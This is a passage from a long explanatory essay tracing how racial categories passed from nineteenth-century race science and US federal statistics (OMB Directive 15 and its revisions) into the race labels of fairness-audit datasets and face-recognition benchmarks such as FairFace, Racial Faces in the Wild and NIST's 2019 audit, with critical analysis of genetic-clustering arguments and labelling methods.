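Besides accurate volumes, Morton's conclusions needed groups that corresponded to real populations, skulls that represented those groups, and a link between skull volume and intelligence. He also had no measurements of body size, and Mitchell suggests in Penn Today's *A new take on the 19th-century skull collection of Samuel Morton* that this may be the biggest fault in his research. Yet some readers have taken the accuracy of the volumes as support for his ranking. Kaplan and colleagues quote Rushton and Rushton, who wrote in 2003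 that Morton's figures for Black and white people "have stood the test of time". Members of a white supremacist web forum celebrated the 2011 study as proof that Gould was a fraud.

The Penn Museum in Philadelphia has held the skulls since 1966. In 2021 it apologised for the collection and promised to return remains to their communities, and in early 2024 it interred the skulls of 19 Black Philadelphians at Eden Cemetery.

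## Census categories and human genetics after 1970

In the 1960s Congress banned discrimination in employment, schooling, housing and voting. Agencies enforcing the new laws had to count people by race to see whom employers hired and schools admitted. In May 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, gave them a common list of racial and ethnic groups, usually called Directive 15.

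### Directive 15

OMB's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977) defines four races and one ethnicity. White people have origins among the "original peoples" of Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. "Asian or Pacific Islander" covers East and Southeast Asia, the Indian subcontinent and the Pacific islands. A Black person has origins in "any of the black racial groups of Africa", a circular definition. American Indians and Alaska Natives must have both descent and a continuing cultural tie to a tribe or community. Hispanic people are those of Spanish culture or origin, "regardless of race". The categories combine geography, culture and an undefined idea of blackness, and no single measurement could sort people into them.

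OMB wrote that the classifications "should not be interpreted as being scientific or anthropological in nature", and that they should not decide who could take part in a federal programme. It wanted agencies to be able to exchange figures, so it let them use finer groups if these added up to the standard ones. It also banned the word "nonwhite" from federal statistics.

OMB left open who should fill in the form. For people of mixed descent, it told agencies to use the category closest to the person's "recognition in his community", which is perceived race. This suited the purpose of detecting discrimination, since employers who discriminate act on what they see, but it meant a clerk had to guess how the community saw the person. The FBI standard behind NIST's mugshot codes uses almost the same wording as OMB for people of Spanish culture or origin, but classifies them as white.

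### From four races to seven categories

The first revision, OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. It also made self-identification the preferred method, except where an observer's judgement was "more practical", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026).

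Counts under the 1997 rules depended heavily on how the Census Bureau handled the answers. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the number of Americans counted as having two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 (2.9% of the population) to 33.8 million in 2020 (10.2%). The Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to changes in the question and in how it coded the answers.

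The 1997 form asked about Hispanic origin and race separately, and many Latinos answered the race question with "Some other race", a box that Congress has required on the census since 2005. OMB (2024) therefore merged the two questions. Its second revision has seven categories. Hispanic or Latino is now listed alongside the races, and a new Middle Eastern or North African category covers people who had previously counted as white. Someone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" has given a complete answer. Forms may not suggest that some of the seven are races and others ethnicities, and OMB now calls all of them "socio-political constructs". Some commenters feared that Afro-Latinos would tick only the Hispanic box and be left out of the count of Black Americans.

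Under the 2024 text, people should choose their own label wherever possible. Otherwise, an agency may ask someone who knows the person, copy an existing record or have an observer judge by eye. For surveys, the agency must note the method. Broward County's defendant records and NIST's mugshots came without such a note.

In late 2026 the revision is in force, but few forms follow it. OMB (2026) gave agencies until 28 March 2027 to submit their plans for adopting it. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that they have until 28 September 2029 to change their forms, and that some have already done so. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) describes how the Bureau decided in May to keep the 1997 categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, the largest survey and an annual one of American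 households. In 2025 an official at a White House agency publicly confirmed that the administration was considering not using the new categories at all (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

The 2030 census may not ask about race. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed dropping the question, on the ground that the count "should be colorblind". The public had submitted 149,928 comments when the comment period closed on 2 November, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the plan. The Bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and could take it from government records, though Contreras notes that the Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts that way. Using records would replace each person's own answer with an entry that someone else may have made.

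### Blumenbach's five and the federal groups

After 1997 the directive had five races, as Blumenbach had five varieties, and most of them pair off.

| Blumenbach, 1795 | Directive, 1977 | Directive, 1997 | Directive, 2024 | People who fall on different sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | White | White | White; Middle Eastern or North African | Indians west of the Ganges: Caucasian for Blumenbach, Asian for OMB |
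| Mongolian | Asian or Pacific Islander | Asian | Asian | The Sami: Mongolian for Blumenbach, white for OMB |
| Ethiopian | Black | Black or African American | Black or African American | Very few |
| American | American Indian or Alaskan Native | American Indian or Alaska Native | American Indian or Alaska Native | The Inuit: Mongolian for Blumenbach, Alaska Native for OMB |
| Malay | Asian or Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Filipinos, Malays and Indonesians: Malay for Blumenbach, Asian for OMB |
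| None | Hispanic, as an ethnicity | Hispanic or Latino, as an ethnicity | Hispanic or Latino | Everyone in the group |

The African one is the closest match, but its boundary has changed. The scholars who invented the category of Hamites had moved Ethiopians and Somalis into the Caucasian race, while OMB's 2024 definition lists both as examples of Black people.

Some of the resemblance between the federal categories and Blumenbach's five races did not come from Blumenbach. The first US census separated white from enslaved people in 1790, five years before he published the name "Caucasian", and took that distinction from the law of slavery. The fifth race, added in 1997, came from a political dispute. Native Hawaiians had asked to be moved from the Asian category to the American Indian one, and OMB instead gave them and other Pacific Islanders their own category. The committee of federal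 education officials that drafted the categories in 1975 classed people from the Indian subcontinent as white, but OMB moved them to the Asian category in the final version.

The evidence is better that nineteenth-century race science affected the census itself. KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024) recounts that scientists petitioned for a "Mulatto" category in the 1850 census so they could study mixed-race people. The political scientist Melissa Nobles, in *Shades of Citizenship* (2000), traces the lobbying to Josiah Nott, the Alabama surgeon who used Morton's skulls to argue for separate origins. The category disappeared in 1930. KFF notes that from then until 1970, enumerators had rules for classifying people of mixed descent and counted anyone both Black and white as Black.

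Documents therefore link OMB's categories to earlier census practice, and the census no longer uses one category that came directly from Morton's circle. OMB gave administrative reasons for its list and cited no naturalist. Its officials may still have found the groups natural because textbooks had taught Blumenbach's names for a century and a half, but that is an inference about their education.

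### How much variation lies between races

A resemblance to Blumenbach's list would matter less if both lists followed a real division of humanity. The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin tested for such a division in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972). He took 17 genes, mostly for blood groups and blood proteins, and sorted the populations for which he had data into seven races. For each gene, he calculated a diversity score for single populations, for whole races and for the species. The score is zero when everybody carries the same variant and rises as several variants become common.

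Lewontin found that, on average, 85.4% of human genetic diversity occurred within single populations. Differences between populations of the same race accounted for 8.3%, and differences between races for 6.3%. He concluded that racial classification was of "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance".

The statistician A. W. F. Edwards objected in *Human Genetic Diversity: Lewontin's Fallacy* (2003) that Lewontin's conclusion considers each gene separately. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another carry some variant. The variance within each group is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the variance of the two groups pooled in equal numbers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 84% of the variation lies within groups, close to Lewontin's figure. Guessing a person's group from this gene alone is wrong 30% of the time. If the guess instead follows the majority of eleven independent genes with the same frequencies,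 the error falls to about 8%, and with 101 genes it is below one in 10,000.

Lewontin's percentages show that a group label is a weak guide to any particular gene. They do not show that races are genetically undetectable, because Edwards was right that small differences in many genes can together identify a group. In Edwards's example, 101 genes identify the group almost perfectly, yet for each gene 30% of members lack the variant most common in the group. Morton, however, needed the label to be informative about one trait, intelligence.

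### Choosing K

In *Genetic Structure of Human Populations* (2002), Noah Rosenberg, Jonathan Pritchard and colleagues looked for groups without defining any in advance. They analysed 1,056 people from 52 populations at 377 places in the genome where the length of a short repeated sequence varies. Differences between individuals of the same population accounted for 93–95% of the genetic variation, and differences between major regions for 3–5%.

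They then used a program called STRUCTURE, which treats each person's genes as drawn from K ancestral clusters. Each cluster has its own frequency for every variant, and each person has a share in every cluster:

Pr(person i carries variant a at site l) = qᵢ₁p₁ₗₐ + qᵢ₂p₂ₗₐ + … + qᵢₖpₖₗₐ

Here qᵢ₁ is person i's share in cluster 1, and p₁ₗₐ is the frequency of the variant in that cluster. If K = 2 and the variant's frequency is 20% in cluster 1 and 60% in cluster 2, a person with a 70% share in cluster 1 and a 30% share in cluster 2 has a 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 32% chance of carrying the variant on a given copy of the gene. The program estimates both the shares and the frequencies by searching for the values that make the observed genes most probable.

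Researchers using STRUCTURE choose K, the number of clusters, before running the program. Statistical checks can compare how well different values fit, but STRUCTURE's designers called their check ad hoc and warned against reading too much biology into the result. Rosenberg and colleagues ran the program with several values of K. At K = 5, the clusters corresponded largely to sub-Saharan Africa; Europe, the Middle East, and Central and South Asia together; East Asia; Oceania; and the Americas. At K = 6, the additional cluster consisted mainly of the Kalash, a small, isolated people in northern Pakistan.

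David Serre and Svante Pääbo replied in *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity* (2004) that the clusters could result from the sampling. A study that collects DNA only in Nigeria, France and China will find three groups even if the variation is gradual. When they sampled people more evenly across the map, they found gradients. Rosenberg and colleagues answered in 2005 with data from 993 genetic sites. They agreed that genetic distance mostly grows smoothly with geographic distance, but found small jumps across oceans, the Himalayas and the Sahara. Crossing such a barrier added about as much genetic distance as travelling 3,100 kilometres on one side of it. These jumps give the clusters some basis in the data, but Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that their evidence should not count as support for any particular concept of biological race.

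### Spencer's argument

*A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2014), by the philosopher Quayshawn Spencer, makes the strongest case that five groups are not arbitrary. Spencer notes that Americans see the word "race" on forms for jobs, schools and loans. Because these forms follow OMB, he argues, one common American use of "race" refers to OMB's five groups. He treats the terms for these groups as names, and a name refers to its bearer even when the description attached to it is wrong. OMB's definitions could therefore contain mistakes and "Asian" would still refer to a particular population.

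He then argues that the best candidates for what the names refer to are the five populations at K = 5, which he calls the "Blumenbach partition". Geneticists can recover these populations from genetic data without using racial labels, and the boundaries between them follow barriers that reduced mating for thousands of years. If the names refer to those populations, race in this American sense is biologically real.

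Spencer denies that the partition gives any reason to think the five populations differ in intelligence, character or worth, so refuting racial hierarchy does not answer his argument. His position is much closer to Blumenbach's than to Morton's.

Critics have questioned the choice of five clusters. Adam Hochman argued in *Against the New Racial Naturalism* (2013) that human genes show structure at many levels and that nothing in biology singles out one level as race. Jonathan Kaplan, who also reanalysed Morton's averages, and Rasmus Winther similarly hold in *Realism, Antirealism, and Conventionalism about Race* (2014) that such clusters depend on the researcher's conventions. The number can also change easily. In 2008, Jun Li and colleagues analysed people from nearly the same 52 populations at about 650,000 sites and presented seven clusters, with Europe, the Middle East, and Central and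 South Asia separate. Spencer can answer that he needs only one real level that American usage happens to name, just as a map can show real provinces without showing every district. That answer is sound as far as it goes, but it makes his argument depend entirely on the match between OMB's names and K = 5.

Census categories match the genetic clusters poorly for some large groups. The census counts more than four million Americans of Indian descent as Asian, but most South Asians in the genetic data cluster with Europeans. Indian Americans choose the Asian category themselves, so if OMB's definition is mistaken about them, they share the mistake. Hawaiians also fit poorly. The Oceanian cluster of 2002 was based on Papuans and Melanesians, but Manfred Kayser and colleagues estimated in 2008 that Polynesians, who include Hawaiians, get about four-fifths of their ancestry from Asia. Many Americans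 also have mixed ancestry. Katarzyna Bryc and colleagues found in 2015 that African Americans' genomes were on average 24% European, and Rosenberg's 52 populations included no African Americans.

OMB's revisions weaken the argument further. The directive listed four races in 1977 and five in 1997, and since 2024 it has had seven categories that agencies must treat as equals, including a Hispanic group that no value of K would be expected to produce. Human genes did not change over that period, so they cannot explain the revisions. Spencer could reply that his thesis concerns usage in the 1997 period, or that ordinary speech has not followed OMB. Either reply would preserve the thesis but make the match with K = 5 look like a coincidence between one list and one setting of K.

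An auditor does not need to settle whether racial categories have a genetic basis. Civil-rights laws forbid treating people worse because of race, and a lender can do that even if the categories have none.

### Census groups as audit labels

Researchers often test fairness methods on public datasets about people, and some of the best known come from federal surveys. They use the Adult dataset, drawn from a 1994 survey, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its race column has the values White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other, and the first four correspond to the federal race categories of 1977. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed replacing it with tasks built from the American Community Survey, including an income task called ACSIncome. That survey follows the 1997 revision of the federal categories,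 so datasets built from it use the newer groups. FairFace, a collection of face photographs, also started from census categories.

These labels are closer to self-declared race than most, although one member of a household often answers for the others. Zhang and Chu used them in *Same Model, Different People* (November 2026) to study whether rounding inside a computer chip can change an audit's verdict. They trained models on 156,532 Californian records from the 2018 survey and tested them on 39,133 more, keeping the records and their race labels fixed while they varied the arithmetic. Race was also one of the models' inputs. Ordinary changes in the arithmetic altered individual decisions but rarely a verdict. In the closest case across all their tasks, a gap crossed their tolerance of 0.05, moving from 0.04999 to 0.0501, when they weighted the records to represent the population.

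The size of the groups is a much larger source of uncertainty. Zhang and Chu merged American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders into one group, "AIAN/NHPI", which has 509 test records against 24,125 for White. If a model gives a positive prediction to half of each group, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 509) = 4.3 percentage points

For White the margin is 0.6 points. The margin for the small group is nearly as wide as the whole tolerance and hundreds of times the shift that rounding produced. The margin is wider still for equalized odds, which requires separate error rates for high and low earners. If 41% of the small group are high earners, as in the full test set, only about 209 records are available to estimate its true positive rate, and at a rate of 80% the margin is 5.4 points. Because demographic parity is measured by the largest gap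 between any two groups, random variation in the smallest group can determine the result.

Merging small groups is reasonable, and the label follows OMB's 2024 rule that a combined category should list the groups it contains instead of being called "other". But no theory of race puts these groups together. Blumenbach placed Hawaiians and Native Americans in different varieties, Rosenberg's clusters separate Oceania from the Americas, and OMB has never put them in one race. If a model selected 30% of one half of the merged group and 50% of the other, the combined rate would be 40%, close to the overall share of high earners, and the audit would miss the difference.

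The people in the group may also be unrepresentative of everyone who identifies with it. KFF found that 81% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 66% of those who identify as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, also identify with another racial or ethnic group. The race code in ACSIncome puts anyone with more than one race in a separate "two or more races" category, so the American Indian or Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander categories leave out many of these people.

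Other groups are missing from the audit. The income task groups people only by race and sex, so Hispanic Californians are spread across the race groups, many of them under White. Californians of Iranian or Lebanese descent are also usually under White. A model could treat either population badly without producing a gap in the results. Because the Bureau is keeping the 1997 categories, race labels from the 2027 survey will have the same problem.

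## Race labels enter computer-vision data, 1990s to 2021

Survey datasets such as ACSIncome contain a race that someone in the household chose. Photographs of faces rarely come with one, and the people in them seldom know that a researcher has collected their picture. From the 1990s to 2021, builders of image datasets therefore used words from a dictionary, categories from government records and guesses from commercial software as race labels.

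### A word from the dictionary

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million web images, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford began to publish in 2009. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020), its makers wanted pictures of as many English nouns as possible, so they took their labels from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table. They entered each noun into search engines and showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read WordNet's definition and clicked on every picture that matched it.

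ImageNet's 21,841 nouns came from WordNet, and 2,832 of them described people. One synonym set listed "Negroid" as another word for a Black person. In 2009 the team deleted every set whose definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but this one stayed because WordNet defined it neutrally, as a person with dark skin whose origins are in Africa. The obsolete racial type thus entered ImageNet as a synonym, without the team having to choose it.

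The label drew wide attention only in September 2019, when the artist Trevor Paglen and the AI researcher Kate Crawford launched ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied ImageNet's categories for people to photographs that visitors uploaded. Jamal Jordan, a journalist at the New York Times, said that each picture he tried came back with tags like "Black, Black African, Negroid, or Negro", according to Hyperallergic's *600,000 Images Removed from AI Database After Art Project Exposes Racist Bias*. The wording came from the taxonomy behind ImageNet. The Mechanical Turk workers only judged whether a picture matched a word they had been given, so their prejudices, which the article suggests had biased the data, cannot explain this tag. Crawford and Paglen's essay, Excavating AI, also examines the taxonomies behind such collections.

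ImageNet's makers announced that they would remove 600,000 images. Twelve graduate students had reviewed the dataset's 2,832 nouns for people and flagged 1,593 as unsafe, either because the word was offensive in itself or because it could be offensive when applied to a stranger in a photograph, as with words for religion or sexual orientation. Yang and colleagues then found that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 nouns described something a viewer could see in a picture.

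The cleaned version came out in 2021, but few people used it. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 models from a popular software library, all trained on the full ImageNet. Only one of the 20 models newer than the cleaned version had used it. Among all 65 models, 24 used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offers, and 38 used copies that companies such as Google and Microsoft had made for themselves.

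ImageNet's racial words had little direct effect on fairness audits. Most research uses a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, and only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Engineers who adapt a model to a new task also usually discard its original labels, although the model may keep some of what it learned from them.

In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) described a list of one million celebrities and a collection of about ten million web photographs of some of them. They wrote that the list covered "all the major races in the world", by which they meant Caucasian, Mongoloid and Negroid, the three types in William Henry Flower's 1885 address. They did not label any photograph by race. They charted the celebrities' professions, nationalities, ages and genders, but not their races, and wrote that the size of the list guaranteed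 its diversity.

### Police records and census groups

The US Department of Defense began FERET, one of the oldest face databases, in 1993. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) report in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* that FERET's makers did not label race. When people asked about the racial make-up of the collection, the makers replied that the key issue at that stage was how well software performed on a large number of people.

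MORPH, a collection of 55,134 arrest photographs from public records, included a recorded race for each picture. For 33 of its roughly 13,600 people, the recorded race differed between photographs. The researchers who prepared the data settled each case by applying whichever race appeared at least half the time, inspecting the pictures and agreeing on a race, or entering "Other". The first rule cannot decide between two photographs with different races, since each race appears exactly half the time. Only about one person in 400 had inconsistent records, but this is weak evidence that the rest were right, because an officer who copied the race from an earlier arrest would also have copied any error.

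Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) created FairFace, the most widely used of these datasets, to correct the shortage of non-white faces in earlier collections. They based its racial categories on the Census Bureau's, with three changes. They counted Latino as a race that a viewer can judge from the face, although the federal standard then treated it as an ethnicity that people of any race could have. They separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people because these groups "look clearly distinct". They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they had found very few pictures of them. The resulting seven groups were White, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian.

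The 108,501 photographs came mainly from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled an initial 7,125 faces to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs, then adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe.

Three Mechanical Turk workers judged the race, gender and age of each face. If at least two agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo took their answer as "ground-truth". This is a low bar. If all three workers picked one of the seven races at random, the chance that at least two would match is:

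1 − (6/7 × 5/7) = 39%

Workers did not guess at random, but when a face puzzled them, the two-of-three rule would often turn a guess into a label. When all three disagreed, three more workers labeled the picture, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if they disagreed too. The dataset therefore has fewer ambiguous faces than the general population, and its groups look more distinct. Finally, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on the labels and rechecked every face where its prediction differed from the workers' label. This can catch careless answers, but it misses errors that workers made often enough for the model to learn.

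For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues had new workers label 1,000 of the FairFace pictures, with only four possible answers: Black, white, neither, or cannot determine. The new labels matched FairFace's in 76% of cases. By comparison, a worker who answered "neither" every time would match 71% if FairFace's seven groups were equal in size, because five of them are neither Black nor white. Workers seldom confused Black and white faces with each other, so most of the disagreement involved the other groups. FairFace is still a standard test. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) uses its labels to grade models that process both pictures and text.

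### Labels from a system under test

In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), Wang, Deng and colleagues built a dataset to test whether face-recognition software works equally well for four groups, which they called Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. They took the photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, a large dataset in which, by their figures, 76.3% of the people were Caucasian and 2.6% Indian.

"Racial Faces in the Wild" assigned people to its four groups in two ways. For Asians and Indians it used the nationality recorded in Freebase, an online database of facts about well-known people. For Caucasians and Africans it used Face++, a commercial program that estimates race from a photograph. It accepted a person only if Face++ gave the same race for most of that person's pictures, and some of the less confident estimates were checked by hand. Each group has about 3,000 people and 10,000 photographs.

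As a result, the four labels measure different things. "Indian" means that a database lists someone's nationality as Indian, so it can include an Indian citizen of European descent and leave out a British actor whose parents came from Delhi. "African" means that Face++ classified the face that way, so it can include an American whose family has lived in Virginia for three centuries and may leave out an Ethiopian or an Egyptian.

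Wang and colleagues then used the dataset to test Face++ itself and three other commercial systems. Each system had to say whether two photographs showed the same person, and the researchers chose pairs that were hard to tell apart. The figures are the percentage of wrong answers.

| System | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12.40 | 17.17 | 20.33 | 24.17 |
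| Face++ | 6.10 | 11.45 | 7.53 | 12.50 |
| Baidu | 10.87 | 13.47 | 9.73 | 22.03 |
| Amazon | 9.55 | 12.80 | 15.13 | 13.73 |

Face++ made the fewest errors in every column. It might have had an unfair advantage in the Caucasian and African columns, because the dataset left out people whose race Face++ could not classify consistently, and Face++ may also be worse at matching those people's faces. The table shows little sign of this advantage. Face++ led the next-best system by 3.5 points for Caucasians and 1.2 for Africans, compared with 1.4 for Indians and 2.2 for Asians, two groups the researchers had chosen by nationality.

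On average, the four systems made almost twice as many errors on African faces as on Caucasian ones, a gap that the labels alone seem unlikely to explain. Wang and colleagues still found differences after training on a racially balanced set of faces, and concluded that some races are "inherently more difficult to recognize". But equal numbers of photographs do not guarantee equal variety or equally good lighting, so the experiment does not show that the remaining difference comes from the faces themselves. Their own results also count against the claim for Asian faces. Microsoft's accuracy was eight points lower for Asians than for Caucasians, while the accuracy of Baidu, a Chinese company, was one point higher.

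### IBM's face measurements

IBM took a different approach in 2019. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, took nearly a million faces from the same Flickr collection as FairFace and measured them. Software found 68 points on each face, which they used to locate 19 anatomical landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, the cheekbones and the tip of the chin. From these they calculated distances and proportions, among them:

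facial index = height from the top of the nose to the chin ÷ width across the cheekbones

nasal index = width of the nose ÷ height of the nose

The nasal index is the width of the nose divided by its height, so a nose 36 millimetres wide and 50 high has an index of 0.72. The dataset took its landmarks from a 1994 manual on measuring the head and face by the anthropometrist Leslie Farkas, and some of its measurements from a 2005 study in which he and others compared faces in "various ethnic groups/races". It also includes scores for symmetry, contrast and skin colour, and estimates of age and gender.

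IBM's measurements clearly resemble craniometry, and the nasal index even measures the broad nose that Huxley and Flower listed as a Negroid trait. But the purpose was different. IBM's researchers wanted developers to be able to check whether a set of training photographs covered the range of human faces, and they preferred continuous measurements to categories. The dataset has no race labels, and so no racial averages to rank, and Merler and colleagues drew no conclusions about anybody's mind. The measurements also do not give head size, because the software first resized each picture so that the eyes fell at fixed points. Distances on the face are therefore relative to the gap between the eyes.

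IBM never sorted the faces into races, so Scheuerman and colleagues go too far when they write that it used the measurements to determine racial annotations. They also describe the project as an attempt to define race through several physical traits. They have some grounds for this, since Merler and colleagues justified the measurements partly by noting that skin colour alone predicts race poorly and that facial proportions matter too.

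### Few databases explained their categories

Scheuerman and colleagues also counted how many face databases said where their categories came from. They searched the computing literature for research on face analysis published between 2014 and 2019, and found 92 image databases in 277 papers. Fifteen of these gave a race for each photograph:

| What the documentation explained | Databases |
|---|---|
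| Neither the source of the categories nor how anyone assigned them | 9 |
| How people or software assigned them, but not the source | 3 |
| Both | 3 |

The three datasets in the last row appear to be IBM's dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and 10k US Adult Faces. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, made for the Gender Shades audit of 2018, records skin type. Only 10k US Adult Faces used racial categories in the ordinary sense. Its makers took the list from questionnaires that Mechanical Turk workers filled in about themselves.

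Another 25 databases described their subjects' race or gender only in general terms, such as percentages for the whole collection, and just one of them named a source. The racial categories varied widely. The Radboud Faces Database had two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while PubFig, a collection of public figures, had White, Asian, Black and Indian. MS-Celeb-1M was the only one of the 92 databases to use "Negroid".

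Scheuerman and colleagues studied what the database builders wrote, and some builders may have worked carefully without describing how. The omission still matters because later users of the photographs cannot tell careful labels from careless ones. Blumenbach kept letters and certificates for each skull, and Morton's catalogue named the sender of most of his, so both collections were better documented on this point than nine of the fifteen databases.

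### NIST counts by country of birth

In its 2019 audit, the US standards agency NIST used the police race codes that came with its mugshots and country of birth for its other photographs, so it did not have to judge anyone's race from a face. To compare people by birthplace, it grouped countries into seven regions.

The audit's main finding was that the rate of false positives, in which software matches photographs of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false non-matches, the error in the invented airport gate example, usually differed by a factor of less than three. In photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for those born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were most common for American Indians,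 a group that FairFace had left out.

A false positive can open a gate to someone using another person's passport, or lead police to the wrong suspect. Differences this large are very unlikely to result from labelling errors. Random mistakes in birthplace or race mix the groups together, so they would normally make such a gap look smaller than it is.

For several algorithms developed in China, the result for East Asians reversed, with low rates of false positives. This suggests that the developers' training photographs matter a great deal, and it is further evidence against the idea that some races' faces are inherently hard to recognise.

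Passports record birthplace, so nobody has to assess a face to assign the label. Birthplace also let NIST report East and West Africans separately, which the police code for Black people does not allow, and NIST considered it "a meaningful factor in its own right" for travel. But birthplace does not indicate descent for people from countries with long histories of immigration, so NIST left those countries out. The birthplace results therefore do not cover Black people born in Britain or Brazil, and for those born in the United States the audit had only the police codes.

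### Four datasets and four classifiers

By 2020 several datasets had racial categories that looked the same. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether the categories matched. They reasoned that a classifier trained on a dataset learns to imitate whoever labelled it, so if the labellers of two datasets used "Black" or "White" in the same way, classifiers trained on those datasets should give a new face the same label.

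Khan and Fu used FairFace, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild (LAOFIW). All four datasets have Black, White, Asian and South Asian categories, under slightly different names. They aligned the faces so that the eyes were in the same place in every picture, then trained a classifier on 80% of each dataset and kept the rest for testing.

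Each classifier matched the official label on 81% to 93% of faces from its own dataset. Its average on faces from the other three datasets was between 72% and 81%. The BFW classifier dropped the most, matching 90% of its own dataset's labels but only 64% of FairFace's. BFW has 20,000 photographs of only 800 people, which probably gave the classifier too little variety to learn from.

Khan and Fu then used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much the four classifiers agreed with one another. The columns show which dataset the faces came from.

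| Label in the dataset | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

The classifiers agreed most about Black faces and least about White faces. Their agreement was lowest for the White faces in FairFace, with a score of 0.44.

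These scores need some care. The usual formula for Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each label occurs. If nearly every face in a group gets the same label, the formula gives a score close to zero, even when the classifiers hardly ever differ. Khan and Fu report scores as high as 0.96 for groups of this kind, which suggests that they used a fixed level of chance, probably one in four because there are four labels. On that assumption, a score can be converted into the probability that two of the classifiers agree about a face:

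probability of agreement = 0.25 + 0.75 × kappa

For Black faces this gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.78 = 84%, and for White faces 71%.

BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could also show that the disagreements were not random. The classifiers agreed on many people in almost every picture but repeatedly gave others conflicting labels. They were more consistent about people labelled Black than about those labelled White or South Asian.

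The classifiers may disagree because the people who labelled the datasets followed different rules, or because the datasets contain different kinds of people, so that each classifier is tested on faces unlike those it was trained on. To find out which was more likely, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, the classifiers trained on thirds agreed with each other more than the four trained on full datasets did, despite having far fewer faces to learn from. Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets follow conflicting rules. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the thirds of a dataset also share its source of photographs and its mix of people.

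### Ethiopian and Gambian faces

Khan and Fu suspected that the high score for Black faces reflected a narrow idea of who is Black. They collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category, and chose pairs of groups that live far apart. The photographs came from lists of public figures, from festivals and from travel photographers who had noted their subjects' ethnicity. The last column below gives the scores converted with the formula above.

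| Group | Region | Faces | Kappa | Probability that two classifiers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 | 92% |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 | 69% |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 | 96% |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 | 78% |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 | 51% |
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 | 97% |
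| Filipino | South East Asia | 32 | 0.47 | 60% |

This pattern may reflect the old Hamitic hypothesis, which counted Ethiopians as Caucasians and placed the "true Negro" in West Africa. The Gambia lies between the Senegal and Niger rivers, the area to which, Du Bois complained, scientists had reduced the "typical Negro". The difference between the two African groups is also too large to be an accident of which faces Khan and Fu picked, since it is about three times its standard error even on the most pessimistic assumption about how much agreement varies from face to face.

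But the same pattern appears in all four pairs. The difference is 0.49 between Koreans and Filipinos, 0.45 between Icelanders and Sardinians, 0.35 between Bengalis and Balochis, and only 0.31 between Gambians and Ethiopians. Classifiers also disagree about Sardinians, and the Hamitic hypothesis isn't needed to explain that.

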